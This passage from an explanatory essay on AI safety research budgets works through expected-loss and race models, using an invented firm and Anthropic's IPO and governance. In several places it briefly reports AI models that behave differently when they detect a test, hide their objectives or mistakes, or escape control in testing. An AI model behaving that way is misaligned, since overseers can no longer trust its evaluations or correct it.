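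Courts could add more conditions. If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to put safeguards in place before testing dangerous models. Florida wants an order barring OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). To comply, the company would need a reliable way to identify users under 13.

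Few such duties exist. When Booth wrote in July 2026, no law governed the security of AI models that companies use internally, although California and New York had rules on reporting the most serious incidents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* has since called on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. Such a law would make a repeat of the July failures less likely and would force OpenAI's competitors to pay for the same protection.

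A legal duty protects a budget very well, but only up to the minimum the law requires. Laws also tend to cover work that an inspector can check, such as access controls and testing a model before release. No such duty covers a five-year programme to understand how models reason, so its supporters will still need to estimate the losses it might prevent.

### Rare events and convenient numbers

A company can estimate the probability of common events from its own records, but it may have no records of a $5 billion accident. Suppose five AI companies have each operated for five years without one. Those 25 company-years are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any yearly chance from zero to about 11%. Fennick's best outlay could therefore be anywhere from nothing to about $135 million. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that next year's models are no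 more dangerous than those of five years ago.

Near misses provide more data. Suppose Fennick loses control of an agent in testing 80 times a year, and one such incident in 800 leads to the $5 billion accident. The yearly chance of the accident is then about 10%. Fennick can count the incidents and see whether a new training method reduces them to 40 a year. It still has to guess the one in 800, but not the whole yearly chance.

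Justifying spending by losses avoided only works if companies keep good records. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and has asked them to log such events systematically. METR also wants deeper investigations of the worst incidents to find out what made the models misbehave. A safety manager should want this too, since a log of near misses is probably the best evidence for an expected-loss calculation.

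Where evidence is weak, people can choose the inputs that produce the budget they want. A safety manager who wants $200 million instead of $124 million only has to raise the estimated cost of the accident from $5 billion to $9 billion. An executive who wants to spend nothing can lower its estimated probability from 10% to 2%. Both could defend their numbers, and the formula would make either budget look carefully calculated.

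Fennick can make this harder by separating the estimates from the request for money. Its security staff could estimate the probability and its finance staff the cost, before either group sees the proposed budget. The board should see a range of results as well as the best guess. If the safety team's project is worthwhile at both a 5% and a 20% chance, the exact figure doesn't matter much. If it is worthwhile only above 15%, the board should ask why anyone believes the chance is that high.

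### Paying to keep a choice open

Another approach is to treat research as an option, a small payment now that lets the company make a better decision later. Suppose Fennick is considering a new way to catch agents that hide what they are doing. The full programme costs $120 million and has a one in four chance of working. If it works, it will avoid $300 million in expected losses. The average benefit is $75 million, which is less than the cost, so Fennick would reject the programme.

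Now suppose Fennick can find out whether the method works by spending the first $20 million on a pilot. Three times out of four, the method fails and Fennick stops there, losing $20 million. One time out of four, it works, and Fennick spends the other $100 million to avoid $300 million in losses, a gain of $200 million before the cost of the pilot. A one-in-four chance of gaining $200 million is worth $50 million on average, which leaves Fennick $30 million ahead after paying for the pilot. The pilot is therefore worth funding, even though approving the full programme all at once would lose money on average.

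This suits safety research better than a single yearly comparison of costs and losses, because much of the research is meant to find out how serious a problem is. It also helps justify keeping a team and a secure test system ready before the company needs them. Having both ready might have spared OpenAI some of the delay to its Astra projects after the break-in.

Options reasoning still relies on guesses, such as the one-in-four chance and the $300 million. It is also easy to abuse, since almost any project might lead to something useful. Before approving the pilot, Fennick should write down which result would justify continuing it, which would justify stopping it, and who will decide.

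The pilot is worthless if nobody acts on its findings. OpenAI had information about the message board in May and an alarm in June, but the test continued. A better detector would have been worth very little in June unless someone had also been willing to stop the test.

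## What the company's own accounts leave out

Fennick's best safety budget of $124 million a year counts only the $5 billion that an accident would cost Fennick. Suppose the accident would also do $45 billion of damage to other people, such as the owners of systems its agents break into, and that Fennick would never have to pay for it. Economists call such a cost an externality. The chance of the accident is still 0.1 ÷ (1 + 0.01z) after spending z million dollars, but the expected loss with no spending is now $5 billion (10% of $50 billion) instead of $500 million:

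best z = (√(0.01 × 5,000) − 1) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 607

The harm is ten times as large, but the best budget is only about five times as large, because each extra dollar achieves less than the last.

| | Fennick spends $124m | Fennick spends $607m |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Fennick's expected loss | $224m | $71m |
| Other people's expected loss | $2,012m | $636m |
| Spending plus all expected losses | $2,360m | $1,314m |

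The larger budget would leave Fennick about $330 million a year worse off and everyone else about $1.4 billion better off. A safety manager can't close this gap with better estimates, because the finance department is right about what is best for Fennick.

### Harm the company never pays for

Courts could close part of the gap by making Fennick pay for more of the damage, but only up to what it owns.

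| Most that Fennick could lose | Best safety budget | Chance of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $0 | 10% |
| $5bn | $124m | 4.5% |
| $20bn | $347m | 2.2% |
| $50bn | $607m | 1.4% |

Commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In 2025, Trout thought that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could easily pay that much, that many start-ups would go bankrupt, and that Anthropic was a borderline case. Anthropic now has $146.6 billion available, so it could probably survive a $20 billion bill, but it couldn't pay for a $700 billion disaster like Chernobyl.

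Trout cites studies of environmental damage as strong evidence that companies take less care when they couldn't pay for the harm. But he doubts that this is the main problem in AI, and thinks competition matters more. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

Self-interest may lead companies to spend enough on preventing failures that customers notice, such as fabricated answers. Trout even describes economic models in which companies with similar products spend too much on safety because each is trying to take the others' customers. The claim that safety budgets are too small is therefore much weaker for reliability research than for research on rare catastrophes.

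Trout cites a survey of machine learning experts that gives some support to this distinction. About 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included work on biased AI. Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. But these are opinions about priorities, and some respondents may just have disliked the bias example.

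Harming people can damage a company's reputation and lose it money even when courts don't make it pay, since customers and staff may leave after an accident. But people often judge a whole industry by its worst accident. If a careless developer caused the AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, careful developers would lose business too. The careless developer also benefits from the good reputation that the others spent money to build.

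### Research that helps rivals

Competitors benefit from a company's safety research without paying for it, so Trout expects companies to neglect exploratory work most. Such work may produce only an idea, which rivals can easily copy. A company has more reason to pay for small improvements to its own filters, which protect its products immediately.

However, Fennick can also benefit when its rivals become safer. Take the earlier example of a $60 million project that would reduce expected losses by $25 million at each of four developers. Suppose a rival's accident costs Fennick half as much as one of its own, because customers lose trust in all AI or governments bring in strict rules. The project is then worth $62.5 million to Fennick ($25 million plus three times $12.5 million), and Fennick should pay for it alone and give the results away. If a rival's accident costs Fennick only a fifth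 as much, the project is worth $40 million and Fennick should turn it down.

Companies can also learn from each other's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a company may delay a release to free-ride on its rivals' experiments, although another company still has to release first. They also find that premature release is more likely when arriving first brings an advantage and when the companies use similar technology.

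### What a race does to the budget

The rewards for releasing a model first could be enormous. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and developers will have to earn a profit on that spending. A manager who wants to delay a model for more tests has to explain what happens if a less careful company releases one first.

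*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

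A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse ÷ µ. The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε ÷ n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal:

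s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

When µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams have a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of these formulas for µ = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
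|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk of disaster, and in these examples more teams always raise it. Surprisingly, information is also dangerous, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. The risk also depends on how much a team can gain by cutting safety. If µ were 4 instead of 1, skill would matter much more than risk-taking, and the chance of disaster for five teams who knew nothing would fall from 80% to 20% at full enmity.

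In the model, there is one race with one winner, and every precaution slows a team down. Real companies compete through a series of AI models, and they can give a safety team chips that would otherwise serve customers. Doing so doesn't have to delay the next AI model.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, each company puts a larger share into speed when there are more companies. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though they expect the AI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

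In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) puts three competing labs into the 18-month model he used for dividing compute, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as would be required under a rule covering all three labs. Most of this gap comes from the contest to lead the market, and much less from ignoring the harm to the other labs.

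That split is less informative than it looks, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would put half their compute into capability research. When he lowers the risk at full speed to 25%, the contest accounts for less than half of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule.

Gan holds safety's share of compute fixed, but his equations allow a rough estimate of how a larger safety budget would affect a lab in a race. If one lab doubled safety research from 5% to 10% of its compute, took the increase entirely from capability research, and its rivals changed nothing, it would finish about 18 days later. Its chance of winning the market would fall from 33.3% to about 32.4%. Together, the delay and the lower chance of winning would reduce its expected value by about 1.6%.

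If the risk at full speed is 75%, the lab should do the research anyway, because its chance of survival rises enough to increase its expected value by about a tenth overall. If the risk were 1% and the research removed the same proportion of it, the lab would gain only about 0.1% and should refuse. Yet in Jones's model, society should spend 15.8% of GDP when the risk is 1%. On these numbers, a race makes the safety budget too small mainly when the company thinks the danger is low but society would still pay a lot to reduce it.

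### Whether one company's caution spreads

Anthropic has long argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top". In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar plans within a few months, and that some companies added filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. Anthropic also says these plans helped shape the state laws on publishing safety practices. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that followed Anthropic.

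The order of events fits Anthropic's account, but Dubach points out that the companies were under similar pressure from regulators and might have written these plans anyway. Copying a plan also costs much less than matching a budget. The other leading developers' safety shares are unknown, so it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic's spending has raised anyone else's.

Anthropic has also found it hard to stay ahead of its rivals' standards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company softened its promise to pause because, if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling stronger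 models, and Anthropic acknowledges that such a situation hasn't arisen yet.

GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human players, suggests how that could happen. A rival's unsafe choice in one round strongly predicted that a player would choose the unsafe option in the next, while the player's own previous choice predicted very little. Boards have more time to think than players in a game, but if they react in a similar way, companies could copy each other's reckless choices as easily as their cautious ones.

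The race models differ on how much one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a company can convince its rivals that it will move cautiously, they should slow down too. In Gan's model, when one lab almost stops capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point drop is just over a quarter of the drop from a rule that binds all three labs. Gan gives every lab the same safety share, so his model can't be used to test Anthropic's fear that a less careful company would take the lead.

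### Remedies from outside the company

Coordinated pacing would reduce what every developer spends on capability research. A company could slow down without losing its place because its rivals would slow down too. Under a common rule that delays the finish by at most a year, the labs in Gan's model put 7.7% of their compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 47%. Fennick would have to decide how to divide the freed chips between customers and safety.

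Companies might manage some of this without a government. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two rivals whose capabilities can exceed what is safe. If the rivals are level with each other and not too far past the safe level, both can find it worthwhile to pause. Once they are further past it, they race. Racing also remains a possible outcome however quickly safety improves, so the companies would still need some reason to trust each other.

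Anthropic has promised to follow some of its stricter recommendations if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. Fennick could set a similar condition in its budget, for example 6% of R&D compute now and 15% once its main rivals accept an audited 15%. By contrast, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but not speed. It would add auditors' fees to Fennick's budget but not change its capability spending.

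Requiring every company to devote a set share of its resources to safety would remove the competitive advantage of spending less on it. It could also make companies race harder, because safer development makes speed less dangerous. In Gan's model, when every lab must use 25% of its compute for safety, capability research rises from 50% to 75% of compute and the probability of catastrophe falls to 54%. The probability would have fallen to about 46% if capability research had stayed at 50%. Gan probably overstates this reaction, because the labs in his model end up with no compute for customers, and their payoffs don't include the revenue they would lose.

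**Levies** would make a company pay for some of the harm it might do to others. The chip tax that Jones brought up would be easy to collect, but it wouldn't depend on how careful a company was. At a 5% rate, Fennick would owe $100 million a year on its R&D compute.

A charge based on risk would do more to change Fennick's behaviour. Trout has proposed that governments charge such premiums for disasters too large for private insurers. If Fennick had to pay the expected cost of the $45 billion of harm an accident would do to others, it would owe about $2 billion a year if it spent $124 million on safety, and $636 million if it spent $607 million. It would choose the larger budget to save money. But somebody would have to estimate the chance of an accident, and Fennick would have more than a billion dollars a year at stake in that estimate.

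**Joint research funded through an insurer** would split the cost of the $60 million project among the four developers, so each would pay $15 million and save $25 million. Car insurers already do something similar by funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Fennick would add its share of the joint research to its budget and could drop projects that duplicated it. But Trout doesn't expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products.

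Public grants suit that speculative work, because no company can expect to earn back the cost. They wouldn't take money from Fennick's budget, but Fennick might have to provide outside researchers with its models, chips and some of its engineers' time. If a grant paid for research that Fennick was already doing, Fennick could cut its own spending by the same amount, and no extra research would happen. A government that wants more safety research should therefore ask a company what it already funds before paying for work in the same area.

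## Making the case to investors, directors and staff

Suppose the managers of Fennick, the invented company, want to spend $607 million a year on safety, which is the best amount when harm to other people is counted. They would have to tell investors that this would leave the company about $330 million a year worse off than spending $124 million. They would also need directors who could lawfully approve the spending and researchers willing to do the work. It is easier to argue that safety is good for business, and Anthropic mostly argued this when it went public.

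### What Anthropic told investors

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, presents the company's legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. In the filing, Anthropic tells investors that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises and that it could lose customers after a safety lapse. It also warns that its precautions could slow improvements in its models.

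That last warning matters because Anthropic's products go out of date quickly. Models released in the previous six months earned more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, or over $13.5 billion (about $1 billion a week). Delaying a new model by a week would cost much less than that, since most customers would keep using the old one. But if precautions put Anthropic six months behind its rivals, it could lose a large part of its business.

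Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic has also called automating AI research a danger. Rijo reports that in an amendment filed on 2 November, the company told investors it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Meeting that definition could trigger extra safety rules. Investors should therefore expect safety costs to rise along with the pressure to move fast.

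Warnings about specific gaps are the most useful for judging a safety budget. Anthropic says that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment (Gadinis, 2026). Nolan adds that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result." An investor could ask at the next results call how much Anthropic spends on each problem.

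Investment analysts tend to treat such problems as ordinary business risks. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes describes AI systems going rogue as an operational risk that grows as agents get more autonomy. It could hurt shareholders through lawsuits, regulation, security costs, slower releases or lost trust. A finance department would list similar expected losses, and a safety manager talking to investors should probably use the same terms. PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before the filing and expected the final score to fall between 5.5 and 8.5, so it evidently thought the details were more likely to lower the score than raise it.

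### What a larger budget would cost shareholders

Anthropic probably spends around $2 billion a year on compute and salaries for safety research, based on the earlier estimates. If the company could rent the extra chips, doubling the programme would reduce its annual profit by about another $2 billion. Investors who value each dollar of lasting annual profit at $20 would value the company at $40 billion less, a drop of under 3% from the $1.5 trillion it was worth when trading began.

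If the chips would otherwise have served waiting customers, the cost would be higher. About $1.6 billion of the extra spending would be compute. At the earlier illustrative figure of $3.44 in sales per dollar of chips, Anthropic would lose about $5.5 billion in sales a year. At the same multiple, that would reduce the company's value by $110 billion, or about 7%. Both estimates are rough and leave out any accidents the research would prevent, but the difference between them is a good reason to tell investors where the chips will come from.

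### What the share sale showed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). They closed the first day at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). That implies an offer price of about $83, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had proposed two days earlier.

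The warnings didn't deter buyers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, beating the record $75 billion that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). This doesn't show that buyers valued safety, because SpaceX had made a very different pitch. Its prospectus described the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of xAI's Grok chatbot as giving users more flexibility and control, Gadinis notes. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so its share sale is weak evidence of what investors think of chatbots.

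Gadinis attributes the contrast to how the two companies make money. xAI relies heavily on advertising, so it needs people to keep chatting, and a less restrained chatbot may hold their attention longer. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which want predictability. An investor who cared only about profit could therefore want Anthropic to spend more on safety than xAI does.

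Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have warned investors about flawed AI in their annual reports since 2018 and 2019 respectively, mainly because it could damage their brands and business. Both companies sell so many other things that safety will probably never be as central to their pitch as it is to Anthropic's. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they also publish regular updates on responsible AI, but investors can't learn from a description of a company's work what share of its research budget goes to safety.

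### How far the law lets directors go

Most large US companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so the state's courts largely decide what their directors can do. According to Gadinis, Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* in July 2026 that directors of a traditional corporation must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization".

In practice, directors still have a lot of freedom to fund safety research. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally won't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and without a personal stake. If Fennick is a traditional corporation, its board could approve $124 million for safety because an accident might cost the company $5 billion. It could probably approve $200 million too, since the company's estimates are uncertain and the net cost of the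 extra spending is small.

The $607 million budget is legally riskier because it is meant to protect people outside the company. Directors who said openly that shareholders should pay for this might lose in court. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the same court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-ads site, whose directors had openly put community service ahead of shareholders' returns. Fennick's directors would have a stronger case if they could show that a catastrophe would also hurt shareholders, by bringing strict new laws or driving away customers.

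Directors can also be sued for paying too little attention to safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder who sued said the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. An AI company's directors could face a similar claim if they never asked for reports on whether its agents were breaking out of test environments. But the duty is to make a good-faith effort to monitor the danger, and a board could meet it without funding much research.

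A safety programme is especially vulnerable when someone offers to buy the company. Gadinis, quoted by Ortutay, argues that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter in 2022 was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties. He says this would have been true even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company. An AI company's directors could face the same problem with a buyer who planned to close the safety team.

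### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity." If Fennick were one too, its board could approve the $607 million and say plainly that much of the benefit would go to other people.

The board could also balance these interests and decide on $124 million. Delaware law protects a balancing decision by informed directors with no personal stake unless it is so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over such a decision, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first closing price, $2 million would buy about 20,600 shares. Someone harmed by one of Anthropic's models couldn't bring such a case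 without owning enough shares.

Anthropic makes a similar point in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explaining that this legal form wasn't enough because it allows directors to consider the public interest but makes them directly accountable only to shareholders. The listed public benefit corporations that Ortutay names, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, also offer little guidance, because they are far smaller than Anthropic and their mistakes are unlikely to endanger humanity.

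### What Anthropic's Trust and founder share can protect

Anthropic's answer was its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes how the Trust elected four of the seven directors before the share sale. Under the new arrangement, the Trust has less power than a count of seats suggests. According to Ortutay, it elects three directors, and other shareholders, including the founders with their 50.1% of the votes, elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

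The special share for Anthropic's founders is meant to protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The share protects a safety budget only while the founders support that budget.

| Threat to the safety budget | What the Trust can do | What the founders' share can do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside shareholders demand cuts | Keep its own directors in place | Outvote the other shareholders |
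| Someone offers to buy the company | Choose directors who would resist | Vote against a merger |
| The founders want to cut it | Replace three directors, perhaps not a majority | Nothing, since the founders control it |
| Managers give the safety team's chips to a product team | Ask its directors to raise the matter | Nothing, unless the founders step in as executives |

Voting rights help least with the problem in the last row, which seems to be what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. Gadinis told Ortutay that the Trust can't make everyday decisions for directors or managers. Anthropic's board may not even have the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), hadn't seen any explicit requirement for that in the prospectus. A dispute over who gets next month's chips is even less likely to reach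 the board unless a written rule requires it, like the one proposed for Fennick.

Shareholders may also be able to change the Trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of shareholders amend the Trust's arrangements without the trustees' consent. The required majority was due to grow over time. The trust agreement isn't public, loops notes, so outsiders can't check how large that majority is now. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Even a fully independent trustee might not know whether 6% of R&D compute is too little.

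OpenAI has a stronger formal check on releases. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all the company's directors, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports. Ordinarily, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough. The committee doesn't set the research budget, but it could refuse to approve a model until OpenAI pays for better evidence. It is hard to judge from outside whether it would. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

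### Recruiting and keeping researchers

Staff can have more power than a board, but they don't always use it to support the safety team. In 2023, a revolt by OpenAI's employees helped bring Altman back after the board fired him. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety.

Researchers do sometimes choose employers because of safety concerns, however. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products, according to Fortune. Jan Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI, where his team had been short of chips. A company can attract such researchers by giving its safety team enough chips, but it can lose them to a competitor if it breaks its promises.

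Retaining staff is usually only part of the case for a larger budget. Suppose Fennick loses 12 of its 60 safety researchers a year, and each departure costs it $1 million in recruiting and lost work. If spending another $24 million on compute halved the number who left, it would save $6 million. Fennick would have to justify the other $18 million by what the research achieves.

The resignations of 2026 suggest that a larger safety budget won't keep some staff. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture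 "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Neither complaint, as reported, was mainly about money, and more computing power for the safety team wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the company shouldn't be building its next model.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging safety-minded staff to quit. The case for leaving is that a respected researcher lends a company credibility and helps it hire others, even if managers ignore the research. The case for staying is that much safety work needs access to unreleased models, and that a company without cautious people may take more risks. It is hard to know which effect is larger, but a researcher who has repeatedly been refused chips has less reason to stay than one whose findings have delayed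 a release.

Staff can check more of the company's claims than investors can. They know how many chips they asked for, how many they received and whether anyone acted on their results. If a recruiter promises generous resources, the new hire will know within a few months whether the company kept the promise. Fennick should write a minimum amount of compute into its offer letters to senior safety researchers and let candidates talk privately with current team members.

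Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of public trading, according to Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. Someone with $10 million of shares could have sold $1 million worth, which makes it easier to resign on principle. But they would still hold $9 million of shares, so they have a reason to worry about anything that might lower the share price, including a delayed model.

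### Objections to the safety pitch

Critics can fairly object that Anthropic's warnings don't bind it to do anything. Companies list risks partly because investors can sue if an important one is left out, so a warning can protect the company even if it spends nothing on addressing the danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation." Speaking openly about risks can therefore create legal risk for the company, but accepting that risk is different from funding research.

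Several points partly answer this. False statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, which makes its factual claims more reliable than those in a speech. Gadinis told Ortutay that a listed company will also face many more questions from investors, and will want to answer them to build trust. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, a stake worth about $75 billion at the company's opening value. That is a much firmer commitment than a warning, but the fund has a broad purpose, so the pledge shouldn't count as safety spending until the fund pays for safety work.

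The filing may also understate the danger. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as routine, and plays down how much it would give up for safety. The filing does devote 69,800 words, about 30% of its length, to risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic tells investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. But Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and an investor who took that estimate seriously would expect existential risk to dominate the filing.

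This is partly because a prospectus is written for investors, who can lose only what they invested. Chakravorti argues that Anthropic's prospectus covers the losses AI could cause shareholders but omits most of the harm it could do to other people. He has compiled a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam, and he finds that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering harm to other people. Such a statement would help with budgets, because a board can't allow for that harm until someone estimates it.

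The harshest objection is that the safety pitch is marketing. Amodei has spoken of "synergies" between safety work and selling to enterprises, telling Fortune that "Businesses value trust and reliability." Gadinis quotes the prospectus, in which the founders recall holding back their most capable model until they had good enough safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." The company did delay the release, but the delay also brought publicity, and outsiders can't tell how much revenue the company gave up.

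A company's safety claims can be true even if they are also marketing. Car makers advertise crash tests because buyers care about them, and the cars may still be safer. But an independent body can crash-test a car, and outsiders can't yet check Anthropic's safety work as thoroughly. Gadinis credits Anthropic with leading the industry in writing safety rules but thinks it has further to go in monitoring and reporting its failures. Until outsiders can check more of this, an investor should give some weight to safety measures that cost Anthropic sales and very little to statements about how much it cares.

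### A one-page budget case for a board

In this example, Fennick is an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its managers argue from the company's long-term interest and list harm to other people separately. The request log, test results and exit interviews are invented.

*Safety research compute for next year*

Fennick's management asks the board to raise safety research compute from $96 million to $120 million, which is 6% of this year's R&D compute. The extra $24 million would come from capability research. Half would pay for training agents to break fewer rules, and half for testing whether the company's newest model hides its mistakes. The current staff can run both projects.

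| Claim | What it rests on | Evidence or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research used 4.8% of R&D compute this year | Chip records checked by the finance department | Evidence |
| Safety teams asked for $125m of compute and got $96m | Log of requests | Evidence |
| The new training method cuts serious rule-breaking by 40% | Tests on a mid-sized model | Evidence for that model, judgment for the next one |
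| An agent has a 20% chance a year of a break-in costing $200m | Near-miss log and estimates by security and finance staff | Mostly judgment |
| An accident costing Fennick $5bn has a 5% to 20% chance a year | Near-miss log and security staff's estimate | Judgment |
| Moving $24m would delay an 18-month capability programme by about three days | Gan's formula for research speed | Judgment |
| More compute would help keep researchers | Four of the 12 who left last year complained about chips | Weak evidence |
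| A $5bn accident could cost other people $45bn | Rough estimate, not used to set this budget | Judgment |

If the method works as well on real agents, the first project would save about $16 million a year and cost $12 million. It would still break even in its first year if the chance of a break-in were 15% instead of 20%. At 10%, the improvement would have to last about a year and a half to cover the cost.

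Management can't offer a similar calculation for the second project, because nobody knows how often the model hides its mistakes. The board would pay $12 million to find out before the model gets access to customers' systems. Management considers this worthwhile because a model that hides its mistakes would make the company's other safety tests less reliable.

Each quarter, the head of safety research will report to the board how much compute the teams requested, received and used. If the training method fails on the next model, the first project will end and its remaining chips will go to other safety research. If the second project finds that the model hides serious mistakes, Fennick won't release it until the board has seen the results and voted.

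## Reporting the spending and checking the report

Fennick's directors can ask for chip records and a log of what the safety teams requested. People outside an AI company mostly rely on what it must publish, what it chooses to publish, and what its auditors are free to tell them. US accounting rules don't require a separate figure for safety research, and the main AI laws and pledges deal mostly with procedures, so most of what outsiders know about safety research budgets comes from voluntary statements and leaks.

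### What the accounts show

US accounting rules treat safety research like any other research. A company generally records research and development as an expense in the period when it does the work, even if the benefit comes years later, and it must disclose the total. That total combines the cost of training agents to break fewer rules with the cost of training stronger models.

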